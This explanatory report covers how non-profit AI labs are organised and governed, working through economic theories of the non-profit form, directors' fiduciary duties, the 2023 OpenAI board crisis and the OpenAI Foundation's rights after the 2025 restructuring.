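# Non-profit AI labs: governance, accountability, and access to compute, data and staff

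## What a non-profit AI lab is and why founders choose the form

A non-profit AI lab is an organisation that does AI research, builds models or datasets, or tests models. It has no owners and is not allowed to pay out its surplus to the people who run it. Most of these labs are small compared with the companies that build the leading AI systems. The main exception is the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls the company behind ChatGPT.

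Three features define the form. First, nobody owns the organisation. It has no shares, so nobody can sell it or draw a dividend from it.

A non-profit may earn a surplus, but the non-distribution constraint bars it from giving that surplus to those who control it. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, by the law professors Hwang and Lund (2025), points out that non-profits often take in more than they spend and generally put the difference back into their work. They may also pay managers salaries, benefits and limited performance pay.

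The last feature is a charitable purpose, a public aim set out in the founding document. The law requires the organisation to use its assets for that aim. Many non-profits, such as social clubs, have no charitable purpose, but non-profit AI labs usually do because tax relief and many grants depend on it.

The legal vehicle varies by country:

- United States: a non-profit corporation under state law, which the federal tax authority exempts under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code.
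- United Kingdom: a charity, often also a company "limited by guarantee", whose members pledge a small sum instead of holding shares.
- Germany: a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*, or e.V.), a body of members that can apply to the tax office for public-benefit status.
- France: an association under a law of 1901, a foundation, or an endowment fund that collects private gifts for work of general interest.
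- Canada: a federal or provincial corporation without share capital, which can apply to register as a charity.

### The kinds of lab

Some of these labs build models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) describes itself as a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014. It releases its OLMo language models with the data and code behind them. Microsoft hired away its former chief executive and leading model researchers (The Decoder, *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*), but the institute still publishes. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, five small models with versions saved throughout training so that researchers can watch abilities develop. Olmicro updates an idea from Pythia, a 2023 set of models from EleutherAI, which began as an online volunteer group in 2020 and later became a non-profit institute.

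Kyutai, a Paris lab that French and American businessmen funded in 2023, works on speech models, among other things. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without goals of its own and to act as a guardrail on other AI systems. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments.

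Other labs supply training data or study AI models and their development. Common Crawl, in the United States, copies large parts of the public web and gives the archive away. LAION, a German registered association, publishes lists of links to images with their captions, which developers have used to train image generators. METR tests whether advanced models can carry out long or dangerous tasks on their own. Its *Privacy Notice* describes it as a 501(c)(3) incorporated in Delaware. Epoch AI tracks trends in AI, such as how much computing power developers use and how models score on tests.

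The Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is also a charity, though it is funded mostly with public money. That funding does not make the government its legal owner, but it does give the government some influence.

OpenAI fits none of these descriptions well. It started as a non-profit research lab in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the non-profit has held 26 percent of a reorganised company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The non-profit's board remains in charge of the business.

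Hwang and Lund call a non-profit that controls a company an "enterprise foundation". Older examples include the Hershey Trust, which owns a minority of the American chocolate maker but holds most of its votes, and the foundation behind the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which has a similar arrangement. Hwang and Lund also include Anthropic, because its founders gave control to a charitable trust with independent trustees, but this stretches the category a long way. Anthropic is a company whose shareholders can profit from it, so it is not a non-profit lab in the sense used here, whatever powers the trust has.

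### Hansmann's answer: contract failure

A non-profit AI lab has no shares, so it cannot raise money by selling them to investors or offer its researchers a stake that might make them rich.

Henry Hansmann gave the standard answer in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that markets work well when buyers can compare products, agree on terms and then check that the seller met them. He called it contract failure when buyers cannot do this. A seller with owners can then cut corners and pass the savings to them, while a seller under the non-distribution constraint has less to gain from doing so. Buyers may therefore prefer the non-profit even if it is less efficient in other respects, as Hansmann accepted it might be.

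Nursing homes were one of his main examples. Many patients are too frail to judge their care or move elsewhere, and an insurer often pays the bill. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* describes the same structure in foreign aid, where a donor who pays for famine relief in a distant country never sees whether the food arrived.

This difference matters a good deal for AI labs. Ira Ellman's reply to Hansmann, *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, confined contract failure to non-profits that serve donors. Ellman thought those that serve customers exist to solve a different problem. Hwang and Lund object that non-profits own companies that make car parts, furniture and chocolate. Buyers can judge these products perfectly well, so mistrust of the seller cannot fully explain the non-profit form.

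### The Glaeser and Shleifer model

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned Hansmann's verbal argument into a model simple enough to work through by hand. It assumed that the founder could be entirely selfish, which made the task harder.

The founder first chooses for-profit or non-profit status, then sells one unit of a product at a price P, promising quality q\*. The founder decides what quality q to deliver only after the sale. The buyer cannot sue over a shortfall, because no court can verify quality.

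Delivering quality q costs c(q) in cash. Breaking the promise costs the founder a further b for each unit of shortfall, either in reputation or in conscience. The founder of a company keeps the profit as income. The founder of a non-profit has to spend it inside the organisation, on things like nicer offices and shorter hours, and values a dollar spent that way at only d, which is less than 1. So the two founders maximise different things:

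- For-profit: P − c(q) − b(q\* − q)
- Non-profit: d[P − c(q)] − b(q\* − q)

The buyer has already paid, so P no longer affects the choice of q. The for-profit founder raises quality until the cost of one more unit equals the penalty it avoids, which gives c′(q) = b. Each dollar of cost lowers the non-profit founder's payoff by only a fraction d of a dollar, so that founder raises quality until d·c′(q) = b.

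Glaeser and Shleifer leave the cost function general. The simplest case is c(q) = q²/2, where each extra unit costs more than the last and c′(q) = q. The company then delivers q = b and the non-profit delivers q = b/d. If b = 1 and d = 0.5, the company delivers 1 and the non-profit delivers 2.

Higher quality would persuade a selfish founder to choose the non-profit form only if it raised the price. Buyers in the model foresee what each kind of seller will do, and they pay z − m(q\* − q), where q\* is the promised quality, q is the quality they expect, z is the price for a fully kept promise, and m is the amount they deduct for each unit of expected shortfall. The figures below use z = 4, m = 2 and q\* = 2.

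| | For-profit | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 1 | 2 |
| Price buyers pay | 2 | 4 |
| Cash cost of quality | 0.5 | 2 |
| Surplus | 1.5 | 2 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 1.5 | 1 |
| Penalty for the shortfall | 1 | 0 |
| Founder's total | 0.5 | 1 |

Here the selfish founder does better by giving up the right to the profits. If buyers care less about quality and m falls to 1, the ranking flips: the company is now worth 1.5 to its founder and the non-profit still 1. The break-even point is m = 1.5. (The paper's Proposition 2 prints this result backwards, with non-profits below the threshold. The proof in its appendix has it the right way round.)

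The prospect of large profits, however, favors the company form. If z rises from 4 to 10 and m stays at 2, the company is worth 6.5 to its founder, compared with 4 for the non-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. OpenAI's history is consistent with this conclusion. It sought for several years to escape the non-profit structure as it built out its commercial products, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

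The second half of the paper lets d fall as money comes in, which is more realistic because the tenth office refurbishment is worth less to a founder than the first. An unrestricted gift to a company leaves c′(q) = b unchanged, and the owner keeps the money. The same gift to a non-profit lowers d. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.4, quality rises from 2 to 2.5. Donors who care about quality therefore have a reason to prefer non-profits even without a tax deduction. They have less reason to give once a lab is rich from other sources, because their gift then changes less. Glaeser and Shleifer think the need for donations is probably the strongest reason for choosing the non-profit form.

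### What the model takes for granted

The argument above holds only if the founder cannot give up non-profit status later. If the founder could collect the non-profit's higher price, then convert to a for-profit company and take the profits, a dollar of surplus would again be worth a full dollar to the founder. Quality would fall back to 1, and buyers who expected this would not pay the higher price.

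Partial doubt about the non-profit commitment removes only part of its benefit. If everyone expects an even chance of conversion before the surplus is spent, a dollar of surplus is worth 0.75 to the founder on average, and quality is about 1.33. Glaeser and Shleifer knew that American hospitals had converted, but still judged the commitment "pretty credible" because the law restricts what the new company can do with the profits. How credible the commitment is for an AI lab depends on the specific mechanisms that bind the lab to its purpose and on who is willing to enforce them.

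The model also assumes that the cost of quality is purely monetary. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory*, a spring 2026 article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes this kind of reasoning. It argues that poor work saves effort as well as money, and that the manager of a non-profit enjoys leisure as much as anyone. In the model, half the cost of quality could instead be the founder's own effort, which the founder feels in full under either status. The company would still deliver a quality of 1, but the non-profit's would fall from 2 to about 1.33. If the whole cost were effort, the two would deliver the same quality.

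The article goes further and concludes that both kinds of seller will cheat by supplying the lowest quality. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, either kind does this only when b is zero, and then both do. That seems right, because b/d multiplies the founder's existing conscience or concern for reputation, so the legal form has no effect on a founder who has neither. The article also casts doubt on the form as a signal of good character, because untrustworthy and inefficient providers give up even less than others by adopting it.

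Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, modelled a founder who deals with buyers repeatedly instead of making a single sale, and found that for-profit status is the better choice where sellers can sustain a reputation. A company that sells monthly AI subscriptions is close to that case, at least for the qualities that subscribers notice.

Finally, d may be unusually high in research. The model's founder gets little from money spent inside the organisation, but many scientists would spend a windfall on more computing time and colleagues anyway, which puts their d near 1. At d = 0.9 the non-profit delivers 1.11, hardly better than the company. Founders with a high d also give up little by accepting non-profit status, which could help explain why researchers found non-profits, but it weakens the case for trusting non-profits more than companies. Glaeser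 and Shleifer's remedy is a governing board, ideally of donors, whose members cannot enjoy the perks or do not want to.

### How well AI research fits

The model depends on buyers who pay more when a producer keeps its promises, but most non-profit labs have few buyers of any kind. Anyone can download Ai2's models or Common Crawl's archive for free, so users cannot reward quality by paying a higher price.

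A deeper mismatch is between the people who buy from a lab and the people its work affects. If a lab finds a way to make AI systems safer, most of the benefit goes to people who never dealt with it. If it releases something dangerous, most of the harm falls on such people too. Buyers pay little or nothing extra to protect strangers, so m in the model is close to zero. With m = 0 and the other numbers as in the table, the company is worth 2.5 to its founder and the non-profit is worth 1.

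The argument still fails if the founder is altruistic. An altruistic founder could run a company, deliver quality 2 out of conviction and still end up with 2, because a surplus is worth more in cash than in perks. Accepting the non-profit restriction helps a founder only if it changes how someone else behaves. For most AI labs, that has to be a donor, a government or a prospective employee. Glaeser and Shleifer do allow for employees, who may commit more to an employer that has less reason to take advantage of them later.

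Hansmann's argument fits evaluators best among non-profit AI labs. Glaeser and Shleifer mention the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies diamonds and is itself a non-profit, presumably so that buyers can believe that sellers have not corrupted it. METR is in much the same position between AI companies and the public. METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from those companies, and the non-distribution constraint does not address that kind of dependence. METR's own funding rules do more to protect its independence than its tax status does.

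Some founders cite pressure from investors, a reason missing from Glaeser and Shleifer's model, where the founder has no investors. LawZero chose the form to be "insulated from market and government pressures", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A lab that sells shares to pay for computing power takes on investors who can later demand faster releases or a sale. A lab without shares avoids this but can still face pressure from its funders, and two governments now provide LawZero with a great deal of money.

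Hwang and Lund develop a similar idea into a general theory. They argue that a sincere purpose can partly replace shareholders by giving managers a direction, motivating staff and giving outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. Removing shareholders also removes a costly group with the power to redirect the mission. They concede that this kind of success is difficult to measure and that much of the evidence is anecdotal. One of their firmer figures is that about 0.9 percent of for-profit American hospitals close each year, compared with about 0.2 percent of non-profit ones. But hospitals have paying patients, and an organisation can survive without keeping to its mission. The theory may suit an established business under a foundation better than a young lab that still has to raise its next large sum.

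Tax advantages may also be a major reason to choose the non-profit form. The 2001 paper played this down, noting that the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, is older than the US income tax and that most American donors get little tax benefit from giving. In a later solo paper, Glaeser called tax advantages central to many non-profits and found it hard to imagine the American non-profit sector thriving without tax-deductible gifts.

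## What the board must do and who chooses its members

The law requires a charity to use its assets for its purpose, and in a non-profit lab the board of directors decides what serves that purpose. British charities call these directors trustees. No shareholder can vote the directors out, so their accountability depends heavily on their fiduciary duties, the legal duties to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation and its purpose.

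David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained these duties to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, he named care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission, the last of which lawyers often call obedience. He said that a board oversees the staff but does not manage the organisation itself. Choosing the chief executive and judging their work is particularly important, and a board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was standard law.

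### Care, loyalty and obedience

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They have to inform themselves, ask questions and take advice on things they do not understand. Musk's lawyers alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. Schizer said that, if this was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Directors who knew and did nothing would probably have breached their duty of care.

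Directors who read the test results, heard the safety team's objections and approved a model's release anyway would not breach their duty, even if the model later did harm. Under what lawyers call the business judgment rule, American courts generally do not second-guess directors who were informed, honest and free of conflicts.

A director who secretly owns part of a cloud company and votes to give it the lab's computing contract breaches the duty of loyalty. There is no breach if the director declares the stake and stays out of the vote, and the other directors pick the company because it made the best offer, even though the director still profits. The House Oversight Committee (2026) has raised a concern of this kind about Altman's outside investments, but so far it has only asked for information.

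The duty of obedience requires a board to keep to the lab's stated purpose. A lab whose charter commits it to open research would breach it by spending its endowment on a secret product for one customer. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that its board has to weigh whether philanthropic money is best spent trying to keep pace with the technology giants on the largest models. Either continuing that effort or leaving it for work on climate or health could serve Ai2's purpose of advancing AI for the common good, so neither choice would be a breach.

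### Who chooses the directors

Many boards fill their own vacancies. This protects the lab's purpose from outsiders who might want to change it, but it also makes a bad board hard to replace. Directors chosen this way answer mostly to one another, and a few departures can shift the balance of power.

In other organisations the members elect the board. This is the default for a German registered association such as LAION, where the members' assembly appoints the directors and can dismiss them. How democratic this is depends on how broad the membership is, and an association needs only seven members to register.

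A founder, funder or government may also have the right to appoint directors. These directors owe their duties to the lab, not to whoever appointed them, so a ministry's nominee who put the ministry's interests ahead of the lab's would breach the duty of loyalty. But a director who wants another term has a reason to listen to whoever can reappoint them.

Funders can have similar influence over a board without the right to appoint its members. Jody Allen, the sister of Ai2's late founder, sits on its board, and GeekWire reports that the institute gets major funding from the Fund for Science and Technology, another Allen organisation. The other directors are unlikely to ignore the family's views. Government grants give Canada and Germany some of the same influence over LawZero, though the grants do not in themselves give either country a board seat. METR refuses money from AI companies, which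 keeps them from gaining this kind of influence. METR is a Delaware corporation, and state law allows it to set out in its founding documents whether its members elect the directors or the board chooses them.

Ai2 also changed leaders in an orderly way. Ali Farhadi, who was both chief executive and a director, discussed his departure with Hilf for about six months before he left in early 2026. By then the institute had full funding for that year's programmes, and the interim chief executive, Peter Clark, had done the job before. The change was easier because Farhadi was leaving by choice.

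### How volunteer labs decide

Even a lab built on volunteers can reserve its largest decisions for a small group. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects. At EleutherAI, the core team has the final say over its two main software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them. Thousands of people use the testing library, so a careless change would break their work. Volunteers have much more freedom elsewhere in EleutherAI. They organise their own projects on its Discord server, and staff who like an idea but have no time for it may ask the person who proposed it to lead the work. This account comes from one EleutherAI interviewee, and the volunteers might describe things differently.

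SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has a similar split. Its founders make the critical decisions about training its Bielik models, while a community with about 100 active members builds data tools and runs educational projects.

BigScience, which produced the BLOOM language model, relied more on committees. More than 1,000 volunteers joined working groups, but the company Hugging Face coordinated them and its chief scientific officer had the final say. Only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of the computing resources. The EleutherAI interviewee thought the committees were slow and tended to produce compromises.

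Volunteers who dislike a decision can leave and, where the licence allows it, copy the code and continue the project elsewhere. This gives a core team some reason to listen to them. OpenAI's employees had no vote on their board in 2023 either, but their threat to leave put far more pressure on it.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit began 2023 with nine directors and lost three during the year. The remaining six were Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist), and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

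On paper, OpenAI's board was very powerful. A majority could remove any director without notice or a formal meeting. Because the non-profit controlled the company that employed the staff and sold ChatGPT, a majority could also dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

The three departures mattered because four votes are a majority on a board of six but not on a board of nine. Sutskever testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board on which most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he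 thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

The outside directors also had complaints. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026), which helps explain why the directors found it hard to give their reasons in a short public statement.

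On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Altman the next day, a Friday, minutes before he lost the job. The board announced that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave no examples. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company within hours.

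Executives then told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting it happen could be consistent with the mission. That same weekend, the board briefly discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, which would have taken over the leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and said the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

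Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return, but the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the new chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also did.

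On Tuesday, 21 November, the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman as CEO, but not as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported the formal reinstatement on 29 November.

### The new board and the WilmerHale review

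Microsoft's executives had discussed possible directors with Altman while his return was still uncertain. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, objected in those words to Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that the executives considered 14 people and vetoed at least two. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described their input as suggestions. None of Microsoft's preferred candidates got a seat at first, although one person they had discussed joined later.

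In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but never the report itself. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

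This last phrase is less favourable to Altman than it sounds, because very little conduct forces a board to dismiss a chief executive. The finding leaves open whether dismissal was a reasonable choice. The line between trust and safety is also less clear than the summary suggests, since one of Toner's complaints was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

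Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and both got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back. The way they were appointed does not show that the review was biased, and Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But readers of the summary cannot check its conclusions against the evidence.

Altman rejoined the board after the review, along with three new directors from philanthropy, law and business. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for staff and created a committee on its mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

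### Why the board lost

The evidence is strongest that the board prepared poorly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

His memo was also weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with the other people involved. At the time he thought he knew Altman's position on whether GPT-4 Turbo should go through the company's safety review, but in the deposition he admitted that he had known it only second-hand and did not know whether the review had taken place.

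The directors did not have Murati's public support either. She had serious complaints about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that he told different people opposite things. But she would not help the board justify its decision to the staff. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

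He also thought the board had received poor legal advice. Experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) put more of the blame on governance.

Another explanation is money, since many employees held a stake in the company and Altman's removal endangered a planned share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), but by then the company's value had risen several times over. These figures establish a motive but do not show that anyone signed because of it. Sutskever held a stake and said he had not been worried about losing it, though his lawyer stopped him from saying how much it was worth. Staff could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision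 or fear of being left behind. Wanting to protect their shares better explains why they wanted Altman back than why they would really have been willing to leave, since a mass departure would have made the shares nearly worthless.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", though he later said the remark was meant to reassure customers. According to GeekWire, he testified that Microsoft had also come to rely heavily on OpenAI's technology, and that it could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI.

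Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff may have put enough pressure on the board by itself. There is no good evidence that Microsoft also threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Few companies could have hired the whole staff and given them the computers to continue the same work, so without the offer, the employees' letter would have been a much weaker threat. Better preparation might have kept some employees on the board's side, but they would still have had the option of moving to Microsoft.

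### Whether the board did its duty

The jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether anyone had breached a duty (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

The main criticism of the directors is that they did not take enough care. They made the most important decision a board can make without properly testing the evidence or asking Altman for his side. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and he "was not trying to deceive the board", as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Nadella called the episode "amateur city". He told the court that a director should have contacted him first and that he never got a clear explanation afterwards, according to Courthouse News.

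The directors' defenders can reply that a board cannot supervise a company whose chief executive does not give it reliable information. Schizer testified that such a failure would be unacceptable, though he was working from facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. The directors also had a reason for secrecy, because Altman or Microsoft, if warned, might have organised resistance before the vote. But secrecy would not excuse a failure to consult the people Sutskever's memo said the directors could speak to, and he did not know whether anyone had spoken to them.

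On the available evidence, the directors had good enough grounds to consider dismissal and the legal power to carry it out, but they handled it carelessly. Their carelessness did not necessarily breach the duty of care, because the business judgment rule allows a good deal of clumsiness.

Toner's remark about letting the company be destroyed is more defensible than it sounds. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that very capable AI benefits humanity, and a charity can sometimes serve its purpose by closing. Sutskever accepted that this could be right in extreme circumstances, but thought it was definitely wrong at the time. By Monday, if Altman did not return, the same team would probably continue the same work inside Microsoft, which has shareholders and no charitable purpose. A director could agree with Toner's principle and still conclude that taking Altman back served the mission better.

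## How a non-profit can control a company: OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had direct authority over the company's managers and used it to dismiss Altman. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since given up most of that authority. It instead has narrower rights, which come from a special class of shares, a contract with the company and agreements with two states. OpenAI arrived at this structure in three stages.

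### From research charity to capped profits

OpenAI's founders incorporated the non-profit in Delaware in December 2015. OpenAI (2017) filed the founding certificate with California's registry of charities. The non-profit's purpose, in its present wording, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* stresses that building AGI is not the purpose. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee, public-interest lawyers and the advocacy group Encode AI, has followed the legal details closely.

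At first OpenAI was a single charity with one board, and the charity employed the staff. The for-profit subsidiary it created in 2019 could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake, but the non-profit controlled it. The subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that governs a limited liability company, also put the charitable mission ahead of everything else, as Not For Private Gain pointed out to the attorneys general in May 2025.

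OpenAI announced in 2019 that its first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that it expected lower multiples for later investors. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything above that. If the investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, for example, $500 million of it would go to the non-profit.

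A ceiling that high on investors' returns matters only if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. Its purpose was to ensure that, if AGI produced enormous profits, most would go to the non-profit, as the public's representative, rather than to the early investors.

OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's inventions excluded it. In principle the non-profit could have built AGI and then declined to sell it.

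### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end non-profit control. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that ran its own affairs, and the non-profit would become a separate charity working in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, were already reviewing OpenAI's plans. In a May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) said that the non-profit would stay in control and would become a significant shareholder. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

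Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the structures before and after. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's control | Could direct the company's management | Appoints the company's directors; must approve safety decisions and certain changes to the structure |
| What the company's directors must put first | The mission | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise they balance it against shareholders' interests |
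| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Non-profit's financial share | About 2 percent, according to press reports, plus all profits above the caps | 26 percent, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the non-profit to govern | No special right |

The Foundation's control does not come from its 26 percent stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent at closing, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

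Whether the Foundation gained or lost money by giving up the caps depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Let C be the most that capped investors and employees could ever have received, and V the total value the company eventually creates for its owners. Leaving aside the old 2 percent stake, the non-profit would have received nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that. It now gets 0.26V, before counting the warrant or any dilution from new shares. The old arrangement is better for the non-profit if V exceeds about 1.35 times C. Suppose C were $1 trillion. If V were also $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $260 billion now. If V were $3 trillion, it would have received $2 trillion, compared with $780 billion now. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in full, so outsiders can't calculate the threshold.

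The warrant is meant to make up some of that loss. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and the number of shares grows with the price. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so if it issued no new shares, its value would have to rise above about $5 trillion for the Foundation to benefit. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive.

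*Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation's 26 percent stake already gives it some reason to want growth. But the warrant pays nothing for moderate success, so it gives the Foundation more reason to favour an all-or-nothing strategy than the ordinary shares do.

### What the special shares control

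The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out most of the Foundation's present rights. The central right comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

Paragraph 7 adds a list of actions that the company cannot take without the Foundation's written approval:

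- changing its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the article of its charter that states the mission
- agreeing to a sale of the company, or of the group's material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- issuing or creating other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for some uses of Class B common stock
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

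These vetoes mostly protect the Foundation's position. They do not let it decide what the company builds, what it charges, how it lobbies or how much it borrows. The Foundation could not use them to block a computing contract worth tens of billions of dollars unless the contract involved one of the listed changes.

The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds the Class N shares. Only its own board can decide to give the shares up.

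#### Why removal is not a "sole" power

The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. This is accurate, because the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than one-third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors at any time, which is true but omits the shareholders' power to remove them.

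The shareholders would find the power of removal hard to use. If the two-thirds threshold counts every share and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. On the ownership figures at closing, the other shareholders could not reach that level without Microsoft. Removal becomes somewhat easier as new share issues reduce the Foundation's percentage.

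If shareholders vote out a director, the Foundation chooses the replacement. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year, but the Foundation would fill all three seats. The power is therefore better suited to discouraging directors from repeatedly opposing profitable decisions than to taking over the board. Because of this pressure on directors, Not For Private Gain argues that any such power weakens the Foundation's control.

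Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), Musk's expert witness, Schizer, found that bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Before that, a simple majority of the non-profit's board was enough. If the company's board has nine members and Altman is the only employee among them, six of the other eight would have to vote to dismiss him.

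The Foundation could get round this by replacing the company's directors and then relying on the new ones to vote for dismissal. But most of the people deciding whether to replace the directors would be voting on their own seats on the company's board.

### A separate rule for safety

The Foundation kept its strongest powers over safety and security. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on these matters, not shareholders' financial interests.

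Suppose safety tests leave some doubt about a new model, and delaying its release by two months would cost $5 billion in sales. Unlike a director of an ordinary PBC, an OpenAI director is not allowed to weigh the lost sales against that doubt. The OpenAI director could still argue that the sales would fund safety research, or that customers would go to a less careful rival, because those are claims about the mission. How much the rule constrains directors depends on how easily the rest of the board accepts such arguments.

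The rule also applies only to "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not clearly extending to other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

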